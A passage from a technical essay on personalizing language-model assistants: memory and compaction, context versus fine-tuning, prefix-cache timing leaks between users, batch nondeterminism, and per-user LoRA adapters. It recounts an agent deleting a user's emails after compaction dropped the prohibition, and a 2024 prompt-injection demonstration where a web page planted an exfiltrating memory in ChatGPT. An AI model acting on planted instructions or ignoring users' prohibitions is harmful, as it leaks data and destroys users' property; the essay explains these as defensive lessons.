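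When a long task is about to overflow the context window, many systems use compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary can omit instructions. *Guardian Angels* cites a case where a user told an agent not to delete their emails, compaction removed the instruction, and the agent deleted the emails. Instructions like this are especially easy to lose because nothing in the work so far depends on them. It would be safer to store prohibitions separately and insert them word for word after every compaction.

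Old facts can also override new ones. Before its latest update, ChatGPT might recommend restaurants in Singapore to a user who had already gone home. Dating the stored facts helps with this, but many changes aren't clearly recorded in the user's history. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner for a couple who have separated, or recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned.

Sometimes the system draws the wrong conclusion from accurate records. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes Gemini inferring from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a parent plays golf, when the parent only goes there because their son plays. A correct note can also cause trouble if it appears where it doesn't belong. *Prosaic Continual Learning* finds that Kimi K2.5, an open model, tends to bring up notes from the start of its context even when they are irrelevant to the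 question, so storing more notes doesn't always help.

Hostile text is the most serious problem, because once it is stored, a single successful attack can keep affecting later conversations. Models read web pages and emails written by strangers, and an instruction hidden in one of them can end up in the user's saved memories. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction that made it send the user's later conversations to a server Rehberger controlled. OpenAI stopped the app from leaking conversations this way, but Rehberger noted that a web page could still plant false memories.

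A memory system can reduce this risk by recording where each note came from and asking the user before it saves anything based on outside text. Asking is harder when the system writes notes in the background, because the user isn't there to answer. Citations don't solve the problem. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) points out that a stale or poisoned document can make an answer look better supported just by being cited.

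### Can context replace training?

Most of these failures concern getting the right text into the context. A separate dispute is about what text can achieve once it is there.

According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, context and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The essay argues that a day's work yields too little data to train on, and that updating weights during use often causes catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Notes avoid both problems, but they take up space in the context window. In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a million-token window and reserves half for the current task. If it adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten daily tasks, it would run out of room in 50 days. If it adds 1,000 tokens a day, it would run out in 500. By then a new model might be out, which could take over the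 notes, compress them and perhaps offer a larger window.

The author also proposes training models to write better notes. A model would finish a task and write its notes, then fresh copies would attempt a mix of related and unrelated tasks with those notes in context. The reward would depend on how well the copies did, minus a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The author knows of no tests of this scheme.

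In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern doubts that better notes would be enough, arguing that a model doesn't really learn a new answer from its context. Training has taught it to solve a large family of problems, and the context is evidence of which one it faces. If training left a problem out, no number of examples will help much. Gwern also disputes the claim about forgetting, and considers the problem largely solved by large models and by mixing a little old data into the new. Corrections to a frozen model, by contrast, have to go into an ever-growing set of instructions, and each addition risks making something else worse.

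Some experiments support the idea that context mostly selects from what a model has already learned. Min, Lyu, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave twelve models examples of classification tasks and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance barely fell, so the models had mainly used the examples to recognise the kind of task. But this seems to depend on the size of the model. Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed the labels and found that small models largely ignored the change, while large ones often followed the new labels even though these contradicted their training.

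A test with Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, comes closer to teaching a model something that training left out. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. From these alone, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all of the benefit came from the translated examples rather than the grammatical explanations. Fine-tuning a small translation model (training it further) on this material gave comparable results. So context can supply a new language to a model that can already translate, but the models made little use of the rules in the book. That is a little worrying for someone whose corrections are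 mostly rules, although current models follow written instructions much better.

Gwern's own evidence is weaker. Gwern reports that chatbots can't imitate Gwern's writing even with 100,000 tokens of it in their contexts. But *Guardian Angels* also attributes this to the training that turns a model into a polite assistant, and mentions that OpenAI deliberately blocks requests to imitate particular writers. Either could cause the failure even if models learned very well from context. Gwern has also had better results in creative writing by making models brainstorm, criticise and revise at length with frozen weights.

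Direct comparisons with fine-tuning often favour context. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) invented facts that a model couldn't have seen. They gave it the same facts either in the context or as training data, then asked questions that required simple inferences, such as reversing a relationship. Overall, the model generalised more flexibly from context, although fine-tuning did well in some cases. Gwern accepts this result and lists related weaknesses of training, including "negation neglect", where a model trained on a denial fails to learn the negation.

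However, fine-tuning improved when Lampinen and colleagues had a model work out in context what the facts implied, then added these inferences to the training data. Gwern proposes much the same remedy, with paraphrases, questions and answers, and explicit comparisons between documents. The two positions are therefore less opposed than they first appear, since the model would first learn in context and training would make that learning permanent.

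The remaining disagreement is mainly about skill. *Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that notes supply information and that real gains in intelligence have to wait for the next model. On knowledge, Qiu cites experiments in which a smaller model with a large store of documents outperformed a larger model without one, using the same amount of training compute. Nobody seems to have run an equally clean test of skills that a professional picks up over years and can't easily put into words.

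The lawyer can run a rough version of that test herself by putting the relevant rules and a few of her own finished contracts directly into the context, bypassing retrieval, and asking for a new draft. If the draft is good, she needs better notes or better search. If it still shows no familiarity with her clients, more stored text probably won't help, and she has a reason to consider changing the model's weights.

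## Keeping users apart when they share caches and batches

The saved caches described so far each served one returning user. Providers can save much more computation through prefix caching, which reuses a cache for everyone whose request begins with the same text. A legal drafting app, for example, might put the same 10,000 tokens of instructions in front of every request. The server can process them once and reuse the keys and values for all the app's customers. The text has to match exactly from the first token, and the requests have to use the same weights, including any adapter.

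Suppose 1,000 people use the app and each sends ten requests in quick succession. The table shows what the shared 10,000 tokens require on the example server with its 70-billion-weight model. The last column uses OpenAI's rates for most of its recent models, which are 1.25 times the normal input price to write a cache and a tenth of the normal price to read it.

| Arrangement | Times the server processes the instructions | Server time | Memory for caches | Tokens billed, converted to full price |
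|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 10,000 | 16 minutes | None kept | 100 million |
| One cache per user | 1,000 | 96 seconds | 3.3 TB | 21.5 million |
| One cache for everyone | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 3.3 GB | 10 million |

Separate caches already avoid 90% of the computing. Memory is the bigger problem. The 1,000 copies would take 3.3 TB, about five times the server's total memory, so most of them would have to move to slower storage or expire between requests. A compact design like that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would reduce the total to about 9 GB, so keeping users apart should take less memory as such designs spread.

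### What a fast reply can reveal

Prefix caching doesn't put one user's text into another user's reply. But a cached prompt gets a faster reply, and many providers also report how many tokens came from the cache. If a long text is already cached the first time a customer sends it, someone else must have sent it recently.

Suppose the lawyer is working on a confidential merger agreement, and an adviser who also has the draft uses the same app. If the app's customers share a cache, the adviser could find out that someone else has submitted the draft, but not who. This would be possible only until the cache expired.

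*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for this kind of sharing at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. The researchers used only their own accounts and random text. Each test compared 250 reply times for text whose beginning they had already sent with 250 for new text. Without caching, the two sets of times should look alike. The researchers counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They started with a single user, then tried two users in the same organization, then users in different organizations.

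Timing tests detected caching at eight providers, and seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organization, as did Anthropic's, and both companies had documented this. The count of eight is probably too low, since DeepSeek also cached prompts but the timings didn't show it. DeepSeek's usage reports indicated that it kept users' caches separate.

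Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

The audit could check whether someone had sent a known text, but the team could not reconstruct unknown prompts. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) later went somewhat further, recovering eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted in a second account on a commercial service. This falls far short of reading a stranger's contract, but a name or a figure in a standard form is much easier to guess than a page of free prose.

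### Customers behind a shared account

A provider can only separate users it can tell apart. If the lawyer subscribes to a drafting app, the app's developer may send everyone's requests to the model provider through one account. Keeping a separate cache for each account then protects her from other companies' customers but not from the app's other users.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that in late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept accounts' caches separate when customers used them directly. But all three showed signs of sharing caches between users when requests came through the accounts of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. At Groq, every test between two OpenRouter users found cached text, compared with about 5% of tests at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own account keys for the provider.

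The problem still existed in 2026. Sun and colleagues examined five open-source gateways, programs that forward requests to model providers, and none gave each customer a separate provider account by default. They also found reuse between accounts for 12 of 28 model listings on OpenRouter, which carried about a third of the traffic.

Gateway operators can't always keep customers' caches apart by opening more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organization, and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of an organization's account. Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organization, so a gateway with more customers than that has to let some of them share a cache unless it can pass the provider a separate identifier for each one.

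OpenAI now accepts such an identifier, and its documentation recommends a separate cache key for each customer or user, partly to prevent one from detecting another's cached text. But OpenAI mostly describes this as separate "cache accounting", so it is unclear whether the key also stops one user's cache from affecting another's reply times or mainly separates their bills.

### What it costs to keep caches apart

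One server can keep different users' caches separate. The serving program vLLM divides text into blocks of 16 tokens and looks up each block by a short fingerprint, which depends on the block's text and the previous block's fingerprint. If the server mixes an extra value, called a salt, into the first fingerprint, all the later ones change too. Requests with different salts therefore don't match, even when their text is identical.

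Measurements of the resulting slowdown vary a lot. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion weights, and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the median wait rose by about 45% on a 14-billion-weight model under moderate load, and that waits on smaller models grew to several times the normal length as load rose.

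Both teams were promoting alternatives to separate caches, so they had some reason to choose tests in which separate caches perform poorly. How much performance is lost by separating caches depends mainly on how much text users have in common. In the datasets that Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% for one set of chats to 63% for a set of task prompts. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send the same long text. That is plausible for ordinary chats but not for an app that starts every request with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions.

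Such an app can share the cache for its public instructions and salt everything after them. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests under this arrangement and estimated that it would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. The shared part must contain nothing confidential, though. If it included a law firm's private template, another customer could still discover that someone was using it.

Some systems try to decide automatically what is safe to share. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, searches prompts for private information and shares the rest. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that watches for text reused by several users and stops sharing it when the pattern looks suspicious. That system achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than fully separate caches, but in the paper's tests both systems left 3% to 4% of prompts unprotected.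 SafeKV missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation for anyone who needs absolute security, which probably includes a law firm.

A provider could also share the cache but hide the speedup. Yan and Zhang's proposed system, Mirage, delays suspicious replies until they look uncached, while the chips use the saved time for other requests. But Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show that hiding the speedup of one reply isn't enough, because the saved time lets other requests finish sooner. They didn't test Mirage, but their objection seems to apply to it.

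They also prove, more generally, that if customers can learn nothing about each other from the cache, an ordinary customer can't gain any speed from text that others have sent. The provider can still save computing, but it has to keep the whole benefit. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, chosen by whoever knows who belongs to each group. For the lawyer, the group might be her firm or the team on a single case. Salts protect only the cache, so they can't stop leaks through weights trained on several customers' data.

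### Why the same request can get a different answer

A request has no access to the text of other requests in its batch, but the number of requests can change its answer by changing the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because the chip rounds after each addition. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

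A forward pass contains many long sums, and the fastest way to divide them among a chip's processing units depends on the batch size. Dividing them differently changes how the results are rounded, so the model may compute slightly different probabilities at a busy hour than at a quiet one. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

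The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open model, in its 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always took the most probable next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. It still got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

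According to Thinking Machines, a server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again. A customer can't arrange this, because the other requests come from strangers. Differences in a server's results are commonly blamed on the chip's parallel processing units finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines says a normal forward pass doesn't depend on that order.

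The company fixed this by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies then came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer. Much of the slowdown came from unoptimized code, so a more careful version could be faster.

Prefix caching can cause small differences in output too. Gu and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's embedding model returned slightly different numbers when the text was cached. They suspected that OpenAI stored the cache at lower precision, but they couldn't confirm it.

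All this makes it hard to reproduce a particular user's result. Suppose the lawyer's assistant leaves an indemnity cap out of a draft and she reports it. To repeat the request, the provider needs the model version, the settings and the full context, including any notes the software retrieved. Even then, the new draft may include the cap because the server's load has changed.

One good draft therefore doesn't show that she was mistaken, so the provider should repeat the request many times. If the error were as rare as "New York City" in the Feynman test, there would be about a 45% chance of not seeing it in 100 attempts. The lawyer should also keep the faulty draft, because it may be impossible to generate again. A machine that handles only one request at a time keeps the batch size constant, but a software update or a different chip can still change the result.

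### What to ask a provider

Providers already document some of this. OpenAI states that it doesn't share prompt caches between organizations, and Microsoft that it doesn't share them between Azure subscriptions. A buyer with confidential material should ask for written answers to several further questions:

- Does the cache separate individual users, teams or only whole organizations, and can the buyer set a finer boundary?
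- If an app or gateway sits in between, does it pass each customer's identity all the way to the provider's cache? Does it still do so when it switches to a backup provider?
- Which text does the provider deliberately share between customers, and who decides that it is public?
- Can another customer's activity affect the buyer's reply times, reported cached tokens or price?
- What is the longest time a cache can survive, and does deleting a conversation delete it? OpenAI's 12-hour setting, for example, guarantees a minimum lifetime and sets no deadline for deletion.
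- Does the provider offer a mode in which the batch size can't change the output, and how much slower is it?
- Which model version, settings and retrieved text does the provider record for each request, and can the buyer get a copy?
- Has anyone outside the company tested the separation between customers, and did they test the same route that the buyer's requests will take?

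## Giving each user a small set of private weights

If better notes don't make the assistant draft the way the lawyer does, the next option is to change the weights. An adapter takes far fewer resources than a full private copy of the model, because everyone still shares the base model.

### How large an adapter is

Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. In a forward pass, the chip multiplies each matrix W by a list of numbers x to get a new list, Wx. If x has k numbers and the new list has d, then W has d × k entries. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them, so storing the change takes as much room as storing W.

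LoRA restricts the change to a much simpler form. It uses two thin matrices, A with r rows and k columns, and B with d rows and r columns. The layer then computes

`Wx + BAx`

The chip first multiplies A by x, which gives only r numbers, and B expands these to d. Each row of A responds to one pattern in the input, and the matching column of B is the correction the layer adds when that pattern appears. The rank, r, limits how many separate corrections the adapter can make to that matrix. Before training, B contains only zeros, so a new adapter has no effect.

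A and B together have r(d + k) entries. The example model with 70 billion weights has seven large matrices in each layer:

| Matrices in each layer | Size of each | Adapter weights at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 2 × 262,144 |
| Key and value | 1,024 × 8,192 | 2 × 147,456 |
| Three in the feed-forward block | 8,192 × 28,672 | 3 × 589,824 |

That makes about 2.6 million adapter weights per layer and 207 million over 80 layers, or 0.3% of the base model. At 16 bits each, they take 0.41 GB. Rank 16 is a realistic choice. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters for seven open models and found a median rank of 16. Three quarters of the adapters covered all seven kinds of matrix.

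An adapter of this size takes as much memory as the KV cache for about 1,260 tokens, or 950 words. It would save memory if it fully replaced more than 950 words of instructions that the lawyer keeps in every context. Her 400 corrections take 5.2 GB as cached context, more than 12 times as much as the adapter. The 570 GB left after loading one copy of the base model could hold about 1,375 adapters, but that would leave no room for anyone's conversation.

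Adapters also take time to read, and each one, like a KV cache, serves only its own user. Reading 169 different adapters takes as long as reading the entire base model. The next table adds adapters to the earlier comparison, assuming every user has a different one.

| Context per user | Users sharing one copy | Users with their own adapters | Cost per token with an adapter, relative to sharing | Same for a private copy |
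|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,739 | 768 | 2.3 times | about 190 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 173 | 154 | 1.12 times | about 20 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 17 | 17 | 1.01 times | about 3 times |

With 10,000 tokens of context, an adapter would raise the monthly cost of the lawyer's place from about $68 to $76. Smaller caches would make adapters relatively more expensive, as they do private copies. With the compact cache design of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a user with an adapter and 100,000 tokens of context would cost about 2.4 times as much as one without an adapter, which is still much less than the 300 times for a private copy.

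### Running different adapters in one batch

A server can use an adapter in two ways. It can merge the adapter by adding BA to W in advance, after which each token costs the same as on the base model. But the merged weights then suit only one user, so merging gives up the savings from sharing. The alternative is to keep the adapter unmerged and compute BAx separately for each request. This lets requests with different adapters share a batch, and takes four steps:

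1. The server finds the adapter that each request needs and loads any that are missing from the chips' memory.
2. The chips multiply W by the inputs of all the requests together.
3. A gather kernel, a small program running on the chip, fetches the right A and B for each request and computes all the corrections in one operation.
4. The chips add each correction to that request's result and move on to the next matrix.

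Early systems started a separate kernel for each adapter, which left most of the chip idle. Two research systems from late 2023 largely solved this. Punica introduced a kernel that handles many adapters at once. S-LoRA kept all adapters in the server's main memory and copied only the active ones to the chips, storing them in small blocks in the same memory pool as the KV caches. Both projects' code has since been archived, but current serving programs use their methods. According to Kliukovkin, vLLM's source code credits Punica for its adapter kernels. When the space for adapters is full, vLLM drops the one that has gone unused the longest.

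If the lawyer comes back after lunch and her adapter is no longer on the chips, a disk that reads 10 GB a second can load it in about 0.04 seconds, too quickly for her to notice. But if a server restarts and 154 users return together, loading all their adapters from one disk takes more than six seconds. Some systems therefore predict which adapters users will need and load them early. Another system, Toppings, has the server's ordinary processor compute the corrections while the adapter loads.

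Adapters with a high rank can slow down requests for lower-rank adapters served alongside them. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 together on a model with 7 billion weights. For the rank-8 requests, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token was 84% longer than when all the requests had rank 8. This happens because the kernels arrange their work around the largest rank in the batch.

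Even when run alone, the rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as the rank-8 one to process a 2,000-token prompt. By the formula above, it adds only about 2% to the model's weights, so most of the delay probably comes from the chip handling many thin matrices inefficiently. The overheads in the table above are therefore closer to lower limits than forecasts.

A server can reuse a cache only for requests with the same adapter, so giving each user a personal adapter also eliminates the savings from shared instructions, as a separate salt for each user would. Kliukovkin lists nine systems that try to reuse caches across adapters. All but one either give approximate results or need specially trained adapters.

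### What the tests leave unproved

Jaiswal and colleagues built LoRAServe to serve adapters of unequal rank. It puts adapters of similar rank on the same servers, moves them as demand changes, and fetches an adapter from another server when necessary. In their tests, it handled up to twice as many requests as earlier systems and needed up to 50% fewer chips.

They also studied a large company that had deployed more than a thousand adapters. For one popular model in one region, the top five adapters received more than 70% of the requests. A provider can merge such popular adapters and give them their own servers. Personal adapters probably wouldn't follow this pattern, because each has only one user. Nearly every request in a batch could need a different adapter, so keeping a few popular ones ready would help much less.

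Public tests provide little evidence about that case. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving many adapters, and among the 47 with a reported adapter count, the median main experiment used 20 adapters. Only ten systems had any test with 1,000 or more, and tests of that size often used random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. One platform, MinT, has a catalogue of a million adapter revisions but kept only 64 of them ready for use in its serving tests.

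Kliukovkin also found no public trace of language-model traffic that records which adapter each request used, so researchers have to invent this part of the workload or derive it from other data. The production trace used to test LoRAServe contained five adapters, and the team relabelled the requests as if they used 50 to 200.

Reported speedups are also hard to compare. Twenty-seven papers use "vLLM" as the baseline, but the name covers at least five different setups. One paper reports up to 57.9 times the throughput of a setup that merges adapters into the model. Another reports a gain of only 5% to 9% over vLLM's built-in support for multiple adapters, a comparison that is more relevant to a provider choosing software today.

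Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for a service with millions of users. A million adapters of the example's size take up 414 TB, which costs about 3 cents per user each month at 8 cents per GB. If 1% of those users were active at once, with 10,000 tokens of context each, about 65 servers could hold their adapters and caches. These estimates suggest that personal adapters are affordable, but no public test has measured waiting times when thousands of people with different adapters come and go. None of the 62 systems guarantees that one customer's heavy use won't slow another's requests. Large providers may have solved these problems privately, so the lack of public evidence is only a reason to ask them for measurements.

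### Training or generating an adapter

The most direct way to make a personal adapter is to train it on the user's history. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes OPPU, a method that trains a separate adapter for each user. In the lawyer's case, software would turn her history into examples, such as a draft clause paired with her corrected version. Training would then adjust A and B to make her version more likely, while W stayed fixed.

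Training with LoRA takes about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* showed in 2025. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning needs three multiplications of about the same size: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how the matrix should change. LoRA skips the third, and its own small matrices add little computation.

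One training pass over the lawyer's two million tokens of notes would take the example server about three minutes and cost 80 cents, assuming the chips run at a realistic 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. Preparing good training examples would probably cost more. A single corrected contract doesn't show that the indemnity rule has an exception for public bodies, so a model would have to write more examples, some involving a public body and some not.

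An adapter may need more training whenever its user's preferences change. *FleetPilot* (2026) avoids this by storing personal information as a searchable collection of adjustments to the model's internal activity. Software can update this collection without training.

A second network, called a hypernetwork, can also generate the adapter directly, without any training for the individual user. Text-to-LoRA generates the adapter from a short description of a task, while Doc-to-LoRA uses a document. Doc-to-LoRA first runs the document through the frozen base model and records the numbers produced at every layer. The hypernetwork compresses these numbers into a few lists and turns each list into one row of A and one column of B. It processes a long document in chunks, and each chunk adds to the adapter's rank.

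The hypernetwork trains on many documents and questions about them. The base model answers each question with the document in its context, and the hypernetwork learns to produce an adapter that leads the model to the same answer without the document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model with 2 billion weights. On a standard reading test, the model with generated adapters achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its context. Generating an adapter took less than a second, while training one on practice questions about the text took more than 100 seconds.

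Training was also less accurate in that comparison. On a smaller sample, ten minutes of training per text reached 65% of the full-text score, against 87% for Doc-to-LoRA, although the researchers expect training to overtake Doc-to-LoRA with enough practice questions. Text-to-LoRA was just as fast but stored facts poorly. That criticism is fairly credible because three of the four Doc-to-LoRA researchers also worked on Text-to-LoRA.

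Losing 17.5% of the score would be a serious problem for a lawyer if the missing answers included break-clause dates. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that a generated adapter may bias the model towards treating every later question as related to the document.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to a much larger model, generating adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens that the generator hadn't seen, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it. This shows that the adapter stores a good deal of the text, but predicting a document's next word is easier than applying its contents to a new case. Devine and colleagues expect that combining an adapter with the original text will be most useful.

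### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if the adapter covers all the layers and has enough capacity for the data. Adapters that covered only the attention matrices, which handle comparisons between tokens, did worse even with the same number of weights. When a low-rank adapter ran out of capacity, it kept learning, but less efficiently than full fine-tuning.

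A rough calculation suggests the lawyer is unlikely to reach that limit. Earlier experiments found that a network can store at most about 2 bits per weight, and memorizing ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token. At those rates, the example adapter could hold about 414 million bits, about 200 times what her notes require. Even a rank-1 adapter would have 13 times the necessary capacity. The real margin is smaller, because the 2-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data.

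Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found much the same in a larger practical test, which trained adapters to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. Those examples contain about 90 times as much text as the lawyer has.

Learning from scores takes even less capacity. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries an answer and receives a reward, each attempt provides about one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, for a total of about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights learned as well as full fine-tuning. If the lawyer only marked each draft as good or bad, the difficulty would be that her marks give little information about what to change.

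### Personal adapters compared with retrieval

Even an adapter with enough capacity may be no better than a few retrieved notes. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on LaMP, a set of tasks where the right answer depends on what a particular user did before. All the methods used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They included OPPU, which trains an adapter for each user, and P2P, which generates one from the user's profile and retrieved history.

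| Task and measure | No personal data | Retrieved history | Adapter trained per user | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films, accuracy | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 52.1% |
| Sorting news, accuracy | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| Predicting product ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.215 |
| Writing headlines, word overlap | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
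| Writing titles for papers, word overlap | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.518 |
| Rewording tweets, word overlap | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.548 |

Trained adapters beat retrieval on five of the six tasks, all except news. The advantage was large for films and product ratings but negligible for tweets. Generated adapters beat retrieval on only three tasks, one of them by a very small margin. A current model would probably use retrieved text better than Llama-2-7B did, so the gap could be narrower. None of the tasks tests a rule with an exception, so the results are more relevant to the lawyer's style than to her indemnity cap.

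This table leaves out an intermediate option, which is one adapter shared by all users. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, trained on many users to make good use of personal examples in the context. The server would then read a single adapter for the whole batch, and each user's state would remain readable text. A provider should try this before paying for a million private adapters.

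Much of what a personal adapter learns may be shared across users. Sui and colleagues found that, on four tasks, 32 directions of change learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

Sui and colleagues used this to build LINEUP, which has 32 small adapter components that all users share. It uses a person's history and current question to choose four of the components, then applies a further correction controlled by eight numbers trained for that user. LINEUP scored best on all six tasks, though its designers ran the comparison themselves. With 1,024 users, it needed 151 MB of storage in total, compared with 8.6 GB for OPPU's adapters. It should also spend less time reading adapter components, because even a very large batch can use no more than 32 different ones.

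The eight numbers take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. At 1 bit per token, that is about enough to memorize three of the lawyer's 400 corrections, so LINEUP would still need her history or a separate store of notes for the rest.

### Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning when servers are busy

The amount and quality of a user's data also affect the choice. Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, analysed this with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose a task has m independent aspects, and the model's original training prepared it for c of them. The user provides n examples. We can write v for the amount of noise in the examples and t for how much tasks vary in each aspect. With many examples, the errors are roughly

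`error with prompting = 2vc/n + (m − c)t`

`error with fine-tuning = 2vm/n`

More examples reduce the first part of the prompting error but not the second, because in this model a prompt can't teach aspects that the original training left out. Fine-tuning can, so it is certain to beat prompting once n exceeds 2vm / ((m − c)t). With few or noisy examples, prompting can be safer, because fine-tuning may fit the noise. The limit on prompting is a formal version of Gwern's argument that context mostly selects from what a model already knows, though the Kalamang experiment suggests that the limit is less strict in real models.

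Zhang and colleagues then added the cost of computing to their model. Each user pays for computing and waits longer when other users need more of it. Everyone chooses fine-tuning when the servers are quiet, but because it takes more computing per example, everyone switches to prompting when the servers are busy enough. At loads in between, the users with the most to gain from fine-tuning keep using it. They also proved that offering both options never lowers the provider's maximum profit in this model. Among 21 major AI platforms, the share that offered both rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025.

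Zhang and colleagues checked the error formulas with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on artificial regression problems, so the lawyer can't use them to work out how many contracts she needs. The analysis also compares the computing needed to personalize a model but leaves out the resources needed to serve it later. A prompt takes up memory in every later conversation, while she can reuse an adapter after training it once. On the example server, that favours an adapter if it replaces more than 950 words of context and she uses it often.

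Prompting still looks better for most of her corrections, because she has only one example of many rules, and some of the rules will change. Her drafting style is a better candidate for an adapter, because twelve years of documents provide plenty of examples and she would struggle to describe it in a page of instructions. Training could run at night, when the servers are less busy.

### When the provider replaces the base model

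An adapter only works with the model it was trained for. If the provider switches to a model whose matrices have different sizes, A and B won't fit. Even if the sizes match, the same positions in x may represent different things, so the corrections could do nothing useful or make the answers worse. The provider could keep the old model running for users with adapters, but as those users moved to the new model, the old model's batches would shrink and its cost per token would rise.

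The provider therefore has to keep the record it used to make the adapter. For the lawyer, that record consists of her original documents and corrections, the training examples made from them, and the dates on which she changed or withdrew a rule. She should keep her own copy in case she changes provider. If the provider protects her privacy by deleting the record after training, it can't make an equivalent adapter for the next model.

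Retraining is a small job for one user but a considerable one for a large service. If a million users each had as much text as the lawyer, one training pass for all of them would take about 50,000 server-hours, which would occupy 300 eight-chip servers for a week and cost about $800,000. Most users have far less text, but the provider would also have to check the new adapters before switching anyone over.

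Generated adapters could make this easier. Most hypernetworks work with only one base model, but Devine and colleagues put at least about 90% of their hypernetwork in a part that different models can share. To support a new model, they train the remaining input and output layers. One pass over each user's documents then produces a new adapter.

PorTAL learns an adaptation once, in a form that doesn't depend on the base model. Moving the adaptation to a new model requires fitting only a small connecting part, and the moved adaptation keeps about 98% of the improvement that a newly trained adapter would give. PorTAL might work without the user's original text, but its tests used models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights and adapters for general tasks. Nobody has shown that it preserves one person's 400 corrections.

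## Updating weights while the model is in use

An adapter that trains at night always lacks the last few hours of its user's work. A system could instead keep training as it works, so that a correction the lawyer makes at ten changes the weights before she asks for another draft at eleven. The basic technique predates the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

### Predict, observe, adjust

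Dynamic evaluation repeats four steps:

1. The model predicts the next stretch of text, token by token, with its current weights.
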